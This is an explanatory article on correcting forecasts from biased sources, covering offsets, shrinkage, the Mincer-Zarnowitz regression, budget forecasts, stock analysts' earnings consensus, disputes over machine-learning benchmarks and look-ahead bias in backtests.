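# Statistical correction of forecasts from sources with known directional bias

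## How a biased forecast is corrected and when correction makes it worse

Bias correction adjusts a forecast by an amount learned from the forecaster's past errors, when those errors lean in one direction. If a finance ministry keeps projecting smaller deficits than it ends up running, anyone with its past projections and the actual deficits can calculate the average gap and add it to the next projection. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of company earnings, election results, construction budgets and artificial intelligence (AI), though the number of known outcomes ranges from many thousands for company earnings to none for AI catastrophe.

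The average gap between past forecasts and outcomes is only an estimate of a source's bias. When the track record (the set of past forecasts with known outcomes) is short, the estimate largely reflects chance, and subtracting it can make a forecast less accurate.

### A motive gives the direction of a bias but not its size

People often suspect a forecast because its author stands to gain from an error in one direction. An optimistic revenue forecast, for instance, lets a government avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected official budget forecasts from 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

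The countries differed a great deal, however. Three years ahead, the American and British forecasts were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP. Chile's showed no optimistic bias, which Frankel credits to institutions that shield its forecasters from political pressure. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Canada may have had a competing motive, since a government that has promised a balanced budget has reason to leave itself some room. In Spain, the government's own growth forecasts came closest to the outcome over the three years to 2025, according to a comparison by the economists Omar Rachedi and Andrés Souza reported in the newspaper Ara.

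The size of a correction has to come from the forecaster's record of past errors. Someone who knew only that governments like good news, and subtracted 1.5% of GDP from every three-year budget forecast, would have removed about half of the American bias but made the Canadian forecasts less accurate.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let the error of a forecast be the forecast minus the outcome, so that a positive error means the forecast was too high. The bias of a source, b, is its average error. Individual errors scatter around that average, and their variance, σ², measures how widely. Mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, is the sum of two parts:

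mean squared error = b² + σ²

A source with bias b = 3 and standard deviation σ = 6 has a mean squared error of 9 + 36 = 45. Subtracting the bias, if it were known exactly, would reduce this to 36 but no further, because four fifths of the original error doesn't come from bias.

The share of forecast error due to bias varies widely. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, applied this decomposition to American business forecasts from 1953 to 1963. One group underpredicted gross national product by an average of 10.8 billion dollars, against a mean outcome of 458.1 billion, and bias made up 39% of its mean squared error. The share was 76% for the same group's forecasts of consumer spending. Another forecaster's bias accounted for less than 5% of its error on national product, so an offset would have barely reduced that error.

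Mincer and Zarnowitz also point out that a biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. A source with b = 3 and σ = 2 has a mean squared error of 13, while an unbiased source with σ = 6 has one of 36, so rejecting the first because it is biased would leave the less accurate forecast.

### Offset or weight

Subtracting a fixed amount, called an offset, from every forecast a source makes corrects a steady bias. An offset can't correct erratic errors because they are unpredictable. The remedy for those is to give the source less weight when combining its forecasts with others.

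Confusing bias with scatter can make a combined forecast much less accurate. For example, a bank's forecasts might run 3 too high with very little scatter (σ = 1), while a university's have no bias but more scatter (σ = 3), with errors independent of the bank's. Their mean squared errors are 10 and 9, so they look about equally accurate. If the bank's bias isn't removed, the best weighted average of the two has a mean squared error of about 4.7. Subtracting 3 from the bank's forecasts and giving them nine tenths of the weight reduces it to 0.9. The bank is by far the better source once its bias is removed, and giving it a low weight would waste most of the information in its forecasts.

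Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the sources share. If ten forecasts are each 3 too high, their average is also 3 too high. The bias therefore has to be corrected either before or after the forecasts are combined. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, suggest correcting it before. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, correct it after, and they note that correcting many individual forecasts means estimating more quantities, with more uncertainty in each.

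Formulas for choosing weights date back to Bates and Granger (1969). If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives the bank's nine tenths. In practice the variances are also estimates, and the gains are modest. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, report that more advanced schemes, such as weighting experts by past performance, have brought only marginal improvements over equal weights. The consensus, the plain mean or median of the available forecasts, is therefore a reasonable default. Offsets can improve accuracy much more than weighting does, but only when the bias is large relative to the scatter and the record is long enough to show it.

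### Where the method came from

The econometrician Henri Theil plotted predictions against outcomes and fitted a straight line through the points, which he called the "optimal linear correction". Mincer and Zarnowitz extended his work into the regression that now carries their names:

outcome = α + β × forecast + residual

If the regression has intercept α = 0 and slope β = 1, the forecasts need no adjustment. If β = 1 but α is not 0, every forecast is off by the same amount on average, and the correction is a constant offset. If β is not 1, the bias depends on the level of the forecast. The regression divides mean squared error into the squared average error b², a part due to the wrong slope, and a residual that no straight-line correction can remove.

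In one set of business investment forecasts covering ten years, the average forecast was 32.0 billion dollars and the average outcome was 32.6 billion, so there was hardly any bias overall. But the fitted line was 13.256 + 0.605 × forecast, which turns a forecast of 40 billion into about 37.5 billion and a forecast of 25 billion into about 28.4 billion. The slope corrects for the forecasters' exaggeration of both good and bad years, which a single offset would have missed.

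Economists adopted the regression mainly to test whether forecasters use their information well. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied it to quarterly surveys going back to 1968. Inflation forecasts, which had tended to be too low, did very poorly on the test, while forecasts of several other variables did much better. A failed test suggests that a better forecast was possible, but it does not show whether anyone could have made that forecast at the time, knowing only the errors observed by then.

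### How many past outcomes an offset needs

Suppose a source has n past errors, each equal to the true bias b plus an independent disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². The mean of these errors is the natural estimate of b. It is right on average, but has variance σ²/n.

Now subtract that average from the source's next forecast. The bias cancels. What remains is the new forecast's own disturbance minus the average of the n old ones, and since these are independent, their variances add:

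- without the offset, expected squared error is b² + σ²
- with the offset, it is σ² + σ²/n, or σ²(1 + 1/n)

The offset reduces the expected squared error only if b² is larger than σ²/n, or equivalently, if n is larger than σ²/b². With b = 3 and σ = 6, that threshold is 36/9, or four past outcomes. Correcting with one past outcome raises the expected squared error from 45 to 72, correcting with four leaves it at 45, and correcting with ten lowers it to 39.6.

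The same factor appears when weather forecasters average an ensemble, a batch of simulations with slightly different starting points. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) derives it for a perfectly reliable ensemble of N members, where the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is (N+1)/N times the variance.

The number of past outcomes needed before a correction helps depends only on the ratio of scatter to bias, and it grows with the square of that ratio. A bias as large as σ needs two outcomes, a bias one fifth of σ needs more than 25, and a bias one tenth of σ needs more than 100. Many records are shorter than that. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) reports that the average participant in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey that began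 in 1968, supplies fewer than ten usable observations. With ten, correcting a participant's forecasts by an individual offset improves them on average only if the bias is more than about a third of σ.

The rule depends on the true bias b, which is unknown. Using the observed average error instead makes correction look better than it is, because the expected square of that average is b² + σ²/n. If errors follow a normal distribution, even a source with no bias will show an average error larger in absolute value than its standard error (σ/√n) about a third of the time.

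A common policy is to correct forecasts only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that they are unbiased. This is stricter than the break-even rule. Correction starts to help when the true bias exceeds one standard error, but conventional tests require an estimated bias of about two, so forecasters who test first miss many worthwhile corrections. That probably explains why *Debiasing forecasts* (2003), which examined the policy under conditions where the test's assumptions held, concluded that always correcting is preferable in most practical contexts. A third option is to always correct, but usually by less than the full estimated bias.

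### Subtracting part of the average error

Shrinkage pulls an estimate based on few data towards a prior value. Here the estimate is the source's average past error, and the simplest prior value is zero, which treats the source as equally likely to err high or low until its record is examined. The amount of pull depends on τ, the standard deviation of true biases across sources of this kind. When τ is small, nearly all such sources are close to unbiased, so a large average error in a short record is probably luck. The record deserves more trust when τ is large, because big biases are then common.

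Suppose the offset is a share s of the observed average. Its expected squared distance from the true bias, across sources, is (1−s)²τ² + s²σ²/n. The left-hand term is the bias left in and the right-hand term is the noise let in. The sum is smallest at

s = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose four past forecasts from a source were too high by 6 on average. The source's errors vary around its bias with a standard deviation of σ = 6, and biases in its field vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ = 3. Noise gives the average error a variance of σ²/4 = 9, which equals τ², so the correction subtracts half the average error, or 3, from the next forecast.

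For a source with a true bias of 3 and the same σ and τ, the expected squared error without correction is 45.

| Past outcomes | Full offset | Share subtracted when shrinking | Shrunken offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 0.20 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 0.33 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 0.50 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 39.6 | 0.71 | 38.6 |
| 20 | 37.8 | 0.83 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 36.4 | 0.96 | 36.3 |

Shrinkage helps most when there are few past outcomes, and by a hundred outcomes the choice of method hardly matters. Shrinkage also limits the damage when a source has no bias. For such a source, applying the full offset estimated from four outcomes raises expected squared error from 36 to 45, while applying half that offset raises it to about 38.

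Shrinkage is meant to work well across many sources, but it undercorrects the most biased ones. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) reviews how economists use the same formula to compare schools and teachers, and shows which cases it harms. With the numbers above, the full offset would have been better for a source whose true bias is more than about 5.2 in either direction.

With many sources, τ can be estimated from the data. The sources' average errors vary partly because their true biases differ and partly by chance, so Hull and Kolesár estimate τ² by subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance of those averages. If the averages had a variance of 18 across sources and each had a noise variance of 9, τ² would be 9. With only one source or a handful, τ is a judgement, and the offset depends heavily on it. In the four-outcome example, τ = 1 gives an offset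 of 0.6 and τ = 6 gives 4.8.

The prior value need not be zero. Hull and Kolesár shrink estimates towards the group's mean, which will often make more sense for forecasters with a common motive. If comparable sources forecast 2 too high on average, the offset in the example becomes 4, halfway between 2 and 6. Motive can affect the calculation, but only through the measured record of similar sources.

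### What the formulas take for granted

All of this holds only if the outcomes were recorded, the bias is stable, the past forecasts are representative of the kind being corrected, and the source does not react to being corrected.

Estimating a forecast's bias requires outcomes, which most predictions about AI lack because so few have come due. Even in official economic statistics, the recorded outcome can change as figures are revised. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, studied survey forecasts of American corporate profits as a share of GDP. The forecasts were too low by a negligible 0.05 percentage points when compared with early official figures, but by 1.2 points when compared with the latest revised figures. When Croushore estimated the bias from the data available at each date, applied the full correction, and scored the result against the early figures,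 the typical error (root mean squared error) grew by more than 30%. A correction half that size still increased the error by about 10%.

Sampling noise cannot explain a failure that big. Croushore's shorter window held 20 quarters, so if errors are independent and the bias is constant, the formula implies that noise can raise mean squared error by at most 5%, or root mean squared error by about 2.5%. He attributes the failure to a bias that changed dramatically over time. His other results suggest that much of the harm came from estimating the bias on one version of the data and scoring the forecasts on another. When he used early figures for both, the loss shrank to between 3% and 5%. When he used the latest figures for both, with a ten-year window, the correction improved the forecasts by nearly 7%.

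Mincer and Zarnowitz wrote that an offset improves future forecasts provided that "the process generating the predicted series remains basically unchanged" and the forecasting method does too. A small data set from Bates and Granger, which Liu and Vasnev reprint, shows how quickly this condition can fail. It holds monthly errors for 1953 from an average of two forecasts of airline passenger miles. From January to April the forecasts were too low by 9.5 on average, but from May to December they were too high every month. Adding 9.5 to each forecast from May onward would have raised the mean squared error for those eight months from 119 to 398.

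Liu and Vasnev adjust each forecast by half of the most recent error, so that the correction follows a drifting bias instead of assuming a fixed one. Over the same eight months, this lowers the mean squared error to 82. They find that about one half is also a good starting point for American survey forecasts, but the benefit largely disappears at a horizon of four quarters, when the latest known error is already old. They also prove that subtracting the true expected error can never raise mean squared error, but note that this is not guaranteed when the correction has to be estimated.

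Eva and Winkler corrected professional economists' average forecasts for three quarters ahead, using only the errors available at each date. A simple offset raised squared errors by 42% for one measure of inflation and by 4% for real GDP growth. The two-parameter Mincer-Zarnowitz regression raised them by 15% for GDP growth. Interest rates were the exception, with the offset cutting squared errors by 6% for the federal funds rate and by nearly 30% for the ten-year Treasury yield. Rates had been falling for decades and forecasters kept underestimating the decline, so the bias stayed in the same direction long enough for a correction based on past errors to work.

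A long, stable record can also mislead if it comes from different conditions or different kinds of forecasters. In Frankel's data, the bias was more than seven times as large at three years as at one year, and it was larger in booms. An offset learned from one-year forecasts in ordinary times would remove little of the bias in a three-year forecast made at the top of an expansion. Frankel also warns that the commodity exporters in his sample, which were less optimistic than the other countries, are there because their governments are open enough to publish budget forecasts. Their record is therefore a poor guide to governments that publish none.

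Finally, forecasters may respond to how others use their numbers. The Stability and Growth Pact limits the deficits of euro countries, and their official forecasts were even more biased than those of other countries. Frankel concludes that political leaders met their targets by adjusting the forecasts rather than the policies. A well-known offset could also lead forecasters to change their numbers. A ministry that expects readers to subtract 1.5% of GDP can add another 1.5% before publishing, and an analyst who deliberately shades earnings forecasts can do the same. The record of past errors would then understate the bias just when people had started to rely on it.

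## Correcting the analysts' consensus on company earnings

Stock analysts, who mostly work for brokerages and investment banks, forecast the earnings per share of the companies they follow, and the companies later announce the actual figures. In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) compared the monthly consensus with announced earnings from 1986 to 2019, using more than a million observations at each of five horizons. The consensus was too high on average at every horizon, by 3 cents a share one quarter ahead, 15 cents one year ahead and 38 cents two years ahead. Annual earnings in the one-year sample averaged $1.17 a share. According to *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004), the bias was very strong in the early 1990s, nearly disappeared between 1993 and 1995, and grew again during the internet bubble.

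This record is easily long enough to support an offset. Although the forecasts are far from independent, because analysts forecast the same annual figure month after month and a recession hits many companies at once, the standard error of the average bias implies that the 1.26 million one-year forecasts are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. The break-even rule requires only 28. But subtracting 15 cents from every one-year forecast would have cut mean squared error by only 3.5%, because errors at individual companies vary so widely around the average. A better correction requires identifying which companies' forecasts are too high.

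### Two ways to predict the error

The accounting researcher Eric So (2012), in *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors*, a draft of a paper published in 2013, compares two ways of doing this. Let E be a company's earnings and A the consensus forecast. X stands for public facts about the company, such as last year's earnings and dividends. Z stands for influences on analysts that outsiders can't observe, which include both private information and pressure to please the company's management. So assumes that

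E = βX + ε

A = γX + δZ + η

where ε and η are noise. (With several public facts, βX is a sum with one term for each.) The error of the consensus is then

A − E = (γ − β)X + δZ + η − ε

The older method, here called the error regression, fits past consensus errors to X and applies the fitted coefficients to each company's latest figures. The coefficients are supposed to estimate γ − β, the amount by which analysts misjudge the importance of each public fact. But the regression leaves Z in the residual, so if Z is correlated with X, the coefficients absorb part of Z's effect.

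Suppose analysts interpret sales growth correctly but add 10 cents to their forecast for any company whose investment banking business their employer wants. If most of those companies have been growing fast, the regression will attribute the extra 10 cents to growth. If the banks then start pursuing mature companies that are borrowing for takeovers, the regression will keep subtracting 10 cents from the forecasts for growing companies, even though analysts no longer inflate them, and will not correct the inflated forecasts for the mature companies.

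So's claim that distorted coefficients are enough to bias the predicted errors is too strong. A regression finds the best straight-line prediction of the error from X whether X causes the error or merely accompanies the cause. The correction in the example works as long as the banks keep courting growing companies. It goes wrong when the relationship between X and Z changes, and So does argue that the distortion can vary across companies and over time. He also points out that adding measures of the analysts' incentives to the regression might not solve the problem, because such measures are incomplete and inexact, and that including them could make the distortion worse.

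So's alternative ignores past forecast errors. It regresses earnings on X to estimate β, and uses the result to calculate a benchmark forecast for each company, C = βX. The predicted error is the gap between the consensus and the benchmark:

A − C = (γ − β)X + δZ + η

The prediction includes Z because it includes the current consensus. If the banks switch to courting mature companies, the consensus for those companies rises above the benchmark and the gap widens at once, without anyone having to measure the pressure or know where it comes from.

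The benchmark method's weakness is that it also counts private information as error. If a company's managers have told analysts about a large new order, the consensus should be above a benchmark calculated from last year's accounts, but the method would treat the whole difference as optimism. How far to trust the difference therefore depends on how much of Z is pressure and how much is knowledge, which can be determined only from data on outcomes.

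### So's test

For his benchmark, So regressed companies' earnings on their figures from the year before, using every company with the necessary accounts. The predictors were earnings, whether the company made a loss, accruals (the part of earnings not yet received in cash), growth in assets, dividends, whether it paid any, the ratio of book value to market value, and the share price. On average, the regression explained 56% of the variation in earnings between companies. He then applied each year's coefficients to the companies' latest accounts to forecast the following year's earnings.

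The sample covers 51,591 company-years from 1980 to 2009. To make sure the accounts would already be public, So waited five months after the end of each company's financial year before comparing the benchmark with the consensus. For a company whose year ends in December, he made the comparison at the end of May and counted only what happened from June onward.

Companies tended to report earnings below the consensus when it was above the benchmark, and above the consensus when it was below the benchmark. Analysts also revised their forecasts towards the benchmark as the announcement approached. On average, the consensus was 22 cents a share too high and the benchmark was 11 cents too low, though the benchmark's average error was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

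Although the benchmark was nearly unbiased, it tracked actual earnings less closely than the consensus did, with an average correlation of 0.729 against 0.778. When So regressed actual earnings on both forecasts, both helped predict them, but the consensus had the larger coefficient.

So also reports a correlation of 0.851 between the two forecasts. Together with the other two correlations, this allows a rough estimate of what the benchmark adds. The consensus alone explains about 60.5% of the variation in earnings between companies, and adding the benchmark raises this to about 62.2%, which reduces the unexplained part by about 4%. The best combination gives the consensus more than twice the weight of the benchmark. If a company's consensus exceeds its benchmark by a dollar more than usual, the best forecast is roughly 30 cents lower.

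To compare the methods, So ran an error regression on the same company figures. Both predicted consensus errors, but the benchmark gap was the stronger predictor, with a t-statistic about three times as large. Once he accounted for the gap, the error regression no longer helped predict how analysts would revise their forecasts.

He then rebuilt two earlier error regressions, one by Hughes, Liu and Su (2008) and the other by Richard Frankel and Charles Lee (1998). Both predicted consensus errors until he controlled for accruals, analysts' long-term growth forecasts and the latest earnings surprise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three controls are among the eight predictors in the Hughes, Liu and Su model. The test therefore measures whether a combination of variables adds anything to several of its own components, and a model could fail it and still correct forecasts well.

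### What a trading return shows about accuracy

So's best-known result concerns stock prices. Each year he ranked companies by the gap between the consensus and the benchmark, scaled by assets, and sorted them into fifths. Buying the fifth where the consensus looked most pessimistic and selling the fifth where it looked most optimistic returned an average of 5.8% in the following year. The strategy made money in 22 of the 30 years.

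Hughes, Liu and Su, as So describes their work, could predict errors in the consensus with an error regression but had found no abnormal return from trading on the predictions. They concluded that investors already allowed for the analysts' bias. In So's view, they found no return because their method predicted the errors too noisily to rank companies well.

Both papers report predictable errors in the consensus, which means it can be corrected. Their results conflict over whether investors had already made the correction. Suppose the consensus for a company is $2.00 and everyone knows that forecasts of this kind run 20 cents too high. The share price will then reflect expected earnings of $1.80, so subtracting 20 cents improves the forecast but earns a trader nothing.

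A correction can be profitable even if it is inaccurate, because a strategy that sorts companies uses only the order of the predicted errors. If So had multiplied every predicted error by five, his portfolios would have held the same shares and earned the same 5.8%, but the corrected forecasts would have been badly wrong. Returns can also come from something other than forecast errors. Van Binsbergen and colleagues use a theoretical model to show that a benchmark less accurate than the consensus can still appear to predict returns, if the two differ in some variable that happened to be related to returns in the period studied.

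Some of So's results suggest that his strategy's return comes from earnings. Companies in the top fifth outperformed those in the bottom fifth by about 34 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the three days around the next quarterly announcement. If the return had accumulated evenly over the year, the difference would have been about 6 basis points. After adjusting for standard risk factors, the return was roughly 5% a year. He did not subtract trading costs, though the strategy trades in each company only once a year. The return was about 1% a year when investor sentiment was low and more than 10% when it was high, which was also when analysts' errors were larger.

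This is good evidence that investors relied too much on analysts. For forecasting, however, the relevant figure is the reduction in squared error, which is about 4% by the rough estimate above.

### The dispute over machine learning

Van Binsbergen and colleagues kept So's idea of an independent benchmark but replaced his regression with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. A tree splits the data repeatedly, each time choosing the variable and threshold that most reduce squared error, and forecasts the average outcome within each final group. In their example, the first split is on past earnings per share. Companies below the threshold get a forecast of 6 cents and the rest get 73 cents. Further splits refine both groups. Their forest had 2,000 trees, each with up to seven levels of splits and fitted to a random 1% of the observations.

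The inputs included 67 financial ratios, share prices, economic statistics and the analysts' own forecasts. Including the consensus lets the algorithm use the analysts' private information instead of treating it all as error. The consensus was one of the most important inputs, alongside past earnings and the share price.

The forest's forecasts had no statistically significant average bias at any horizon, and their squared errors were smaller than the consensus's. The table compares the forest's published results with those of an offset equal to the average consensus error over the whole period.

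| Horizon | Consensus bias ($ per share) | Mean squared error of consensus | After subtracting the average bias | Random forest, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Two quarters | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| One year | 0.154 | 0.686 | 0.662 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 0.384 | 2.009 | 1.862 | 1.897 |

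The forest beat the offset at the quarterly horizons but not at the one-year or two-year horizons, where the bias was largest. The comparison is unfair to the forest in one respect, because the offset uses the average error from 1986 to 2019, which nobody could have known in 1986. This flaw, called look-ahead bias, occurs when a test lets a method use information that was unavailable when the forecast was made.

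The paper reports that selling the companies with the most optimistic consensus and buying those with the least optimistic earned a monthly alpha of 1.54%. Alpha here is the return left after adjusting for exposure to five common risk factors. That is more than 18% a year before compounding, against about 5% for So's strategy.

The paper also criticised linear benchmarks such as So's. The authors found that linear forecasts were less accurate than the consensus, and that most or all of the trading return from So's method disappeared after the 2000s. They blamed the choice of predictors, which So took from work that Fama and French published in the 2000s. But his test begins in 1980, when no one could have known that these predictors would do well.

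Two years later, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attributed the random forest's advantage over earlier methods to look-ahead bias in the forest itself. When they removed the bias, the alpha disappeared. Linear models then forecast earnings as accurately as the forest and earned higher trading profits. Other machine-learning models, alone or in combination, did not restore the alpha.

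Van Binsbergen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They last revised their working paper in January 2023, well before the critique. Zhu has posted the critique's code and data online.

The upward bias of the consensus and its growth with the horizon are unaffected, because they come from comparing forecasts with announced earnings. The 1.54% alpha and the claim that machine learning beats linear models at this task do not hold. The forest's squared errors in the table are also suspect, since they come from the same forecasts. The finding that linear benchmarks are less accurate than the consensus still looks sound, and So's own correlations support it. It is less clear how much So's strategy has earned since 2000, because linear models can outperform a random forest that earns nothing and still earn little.

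### How look-ahead bias gets into a test

Earnings data offer several ways for future information to leak into a test, and a careful researcher can block one and miss another.

The simplest error is to date earnings by the end of the period they cover instead of the day they were announced. Van Binsbergen and colleagues noted in slides presented in December 2020 that analysts keep forecasting until the announcement, two to three months after the period ends. A company whose financial year ends in December might announce its earnings in March. If a program files those earnings under December, a model trained in January will learn from results that no one outside the company has seen. The five-month delay that So uses guards against this.

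Stock splits cause a subtler problem. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 a share, the benchmark is also $2.00, and the company later splits each share into two. A database that adjusts old records for splits will show the consensus as $1.00. If the benchmark is still calculated on the old number of shares, the consensus will look far too pessimistic. Companies tend to split their shares after performing well, so this error would make the test appear to predict which companies would do well. Eric So avoided the problem by using the unadjusted records.

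The choice of predictors can also leak later knowledge into a test, even if every number in the test was public at the time. *Real Time ML* (2024), a paper on forecasting stock returns, gives the example of asset growth, which investors are unlikely to have singled out as a predictor before researchers published the finding in the mid-2000s. To avoid this problem, the paper starts from more than 18,000 signals instead of the few that later became famous. Asset growth is also one of So's predictors, though he uses it to forecast earnings. He partly answers the criticism with a test that used only last year's earnings as the benchmark, a choice that requires no hindsight. The gap still predicted consensus errors and returns, though less strongly.

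Language models pose a further difficulty because their training text may contain the outcomes they are asked to forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures this by asking a model which way a stock moved on a given date without showing it the news. The more probability the model puts on "up" or "down", the more it may be relying on memorized outcomes.

To put their strategy's large returns in context, van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the forest's forecasts with the earnings that companies later announced, and the returns became many times larger. If perfect knowledge of future earnings raises returns that much, even a small leak of it into the forecasts could produce a large alpha. Squared error is probably less sensitive to such a leak, which is another reason to judge a correction by its accuracy.

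### Most machine forecasts fail, but some corrections work

Machine learning may still improve on analysts' forecasts, despite Zhang and colleagues' result. *Expectations Matter* (2026), by Campbell, Ham, Lu and Wood, examines how much a model's performance against analysts depends on how researchers build it. The team trained 3,024 versions, and 80% of them failed to beat the analysts, but the best version beat them consistently, according to *Can AI beat your analyst?*, an article by Terry College of Business, at the first author's university.

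That 80% is a share of the combinations the team chose to try, not the probability that a well-designed model will fail. It does show how easily researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Choosing a model in hindsight is also risky, because the best of 3,024 will look good partly by luck. The team reports that the best design choices stayed the same over time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

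One of the three choices that mattered most was to minimise the mean absolute error instead of the squared error. Squared error weights a $4 miss sixteen times as heavily as a $1 miss, so a few extreme results can dominate the fit, while absolute error weights it only four times as heavily. However, the model then estimates the median outcome. If a few companies suffer huge losses, the median will be above the mean, and the forecasts will be somewhat too high on average even when the model works as intended.

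Another was to select the model's settings by testing them on later periods than those used for training. The last was to have the model correct the analysts' forecasts instead of predicting earnings from scratch. Lu told Terry College of Business that models without analysts' forecasts as input did worse than the analysts.

This only seems to contradict So, who found that predicting earnings worked better than predicting errors. So's error regression left out the current consensus, whereas the best model in *Expectations Matter* takes the current forecast into account, correcting biases related mainly to analysts' past errors, the level of earnings they forecast, and the share price.

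With a linear model, the distinction disappears once the consensus is among the predictors. A regression of the error on X and A,

A − E = a + bX + cA

can be rearranged as

E = −a − bX + (1 − c)A

which is a regression of earnings on the same variables. Both give the same forecast. Decision trees are different because they can only output averages for groups of companies. A tree that predicts earnings needs many splits just to reproduce the range of the consensus, and only then can it start to improve on it. A tree that predicts the error starts from the consensus and uses every split on the bias. This probably explains part of the advantage Lu describes. The 2023 random forest had the consensus among its inputs but predicted earnings directly.

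The gains have narrowed in recent years but remain substantial for small companies, while Lu calls them modest for large ones. He suggests that a company's only analyst has no colleagues' forecasts to compare with, so individual biases persist in the consensus. The forecast horizon may also matter. *ML forecasts trump analyst coverage over long horizons*, an article in the trade publication Top1000funds, describes another paper in which machine forecasts were significantly more accurate than analysts' over long horizons, where the consensus is also most biased.

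*Expectations Matter* finds that share prices largely but not fully allow for the predictable part of the analysts' bias, and that the rest can take up to nine months to show up in prices. This result falls between the conflicting findings of So and of Hughes, Liu and Su.

### The benchmark's errors enter the correction

The gap between consensus and benchmark can be written as

A − C = (A − E) − (C − E)

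or the consensus's error minus the benchmark's error. In So's data the consensus was 22 cents too high and the benchmark 11 cents too low, so the average gap was 33 cents, and a third of it was the benchmark's own error. Subtracting the whole gap would have turned forecasts that were 22 cents too high into forecasts that were 11 cents too low. The benchmark passed a statistical test for being unbiased, but its average error had a standard error of 7 cents, against 4.5 cents for the consensus. The analysts' record of past errors was thus the better guide to their average bias. What the benchmark adds is information about which companies' forecasts are further off than the average.

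So's appendix subtracts each source's average error and then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights inversely proportional to the variances. Subtracting a share s of the gap between forecasts A and C from A also gives a weighted average, because A − s(A − C) equals (1 − s)A + sC.

These weights assume that the two sources' errors are independent, an assumption So makes for simplicity. But an unexpected recession or factory fire lowers earnings relative to both forecasts, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose that, after removing the average errors, the consensus's errors have a standard deviation of 60 cents and the benchmark's 70 cents. If the errors were independent, the best correction would subtract 42% of the gap between the two forecasts from the consensus and reduce mean squared error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best correction subtracts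 only 13% of the gap and reduces mean squared error by about 1%. Subtracting 42% would then raise it by 3%.

A more flexible algorithm can learn the right share from the data, but it can also learn the data's biases. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) uses a simulated market to study how biases in training data affect the resulting predictions.

A benchmark is most useful when the forecaster has no record of analysts' past errors on a company. A forecaster can calculate So's benchmark from only one year of a company's accounts, which lets him correct the consensus for a company that analysts have just begun to follow. But the benchmark's coefficients, and the share of the gap between consensus and benchmark worth subtracting, come from decades of announced earnings at thousands of other companies.

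## Correcting individual analysts who may shade their forecasts on purpose

The consensus averages analysts with different habits and motives. Where past errors are on record, a forecaster can also correct each analyst's forecasts separately. The most useful analyst may then be one whose published forecasts are always wrong in a predictable way.

*Analyst Forecast Consistency* (Hilary and Hsu, 2013) illustrates this with two imaginary analysts. Analyst A's forecasts are always three cents a share below the earnings the company later reports. Analyst B's are two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. B is closer every time, with a mean squared error of 4 against A's 9. But adding three cents to A's forecasts makes them exact, while B's mean squared error stays at 4 because B has no consistent bias to correct.

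Low forecasts like A's are common and may well be deliberate. Managers like to announce earnings that beat the forecasts, and an analyst who makes this easy may get better access to information in return. Hilary and Hsu call this lowballing. It can coexist with the upward bias of the consensus because the two occur at different times. *Robust Measures of Earnings Surprises* (Chiang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) cites a large literature showing that analysts' forecasts start the year too high and are then lowered to a level the company can beat. Hilary and Hsu use each analyst's last forecast before the announcement.

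### Investors respond more to consistent analysts

Hilary and Hsu's sample has 38,096 pairs of one analyst and one company, with quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006. They required at least eight quarters of experience from each analyst and at least five analysts for each company. For each pair they calculated the standard deviation of the analyst's errors, then ranked the analysts who followed the same company. The consistency score is

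1 − (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

so the most consistent of five analysts scores 1, the next 0.75 and the least consistent 0. Ranking within a company prevents a shock that upsets everyone's forecasts, such as a strike, from counting against any one analyst. The accuracy score works in a similar way, but ranks the absolute errors in each quarter and averages the results.

Hilary and Hsu then measured how strongly the share price moved in the three days around an analyst's revisions. The price response was stronger by about 47% of the median for analysts one standard deviation higher on consistency, and by about 11% for those one standard deviation higher on accuracy. The regression coefficients were 8.71 for consistency and 1.97 for accuracy, but a few extreme price responses account for some of the gap. When they took square roots to reduce the influence of these extremes, the coefficients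 were 0.72 and 0.45.

The main test also has look-ahead bias. It measures consistency over the whole period, so it relates a price move in 1996 partly to errors the analyst would make in 2003. When Hilary and Hsu used only the previous eight quarters, consistency still strengthened the price response, but the z-statistic fell from 11.16 to 2.12, just above the usual threshold for significance. Accuracy no longer had a significant effect.

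Consistent analysts may just have good sources inside the company. To check, Hilary and Hsu compared the price response to analysts' first six forecasts with their consistency over the next six, and found no relationship. They conclude that investors value consistency itself once they have had time to observe it. But investors would also need time to learn who has good sources, so the test doesn't quite rule out that explanation.

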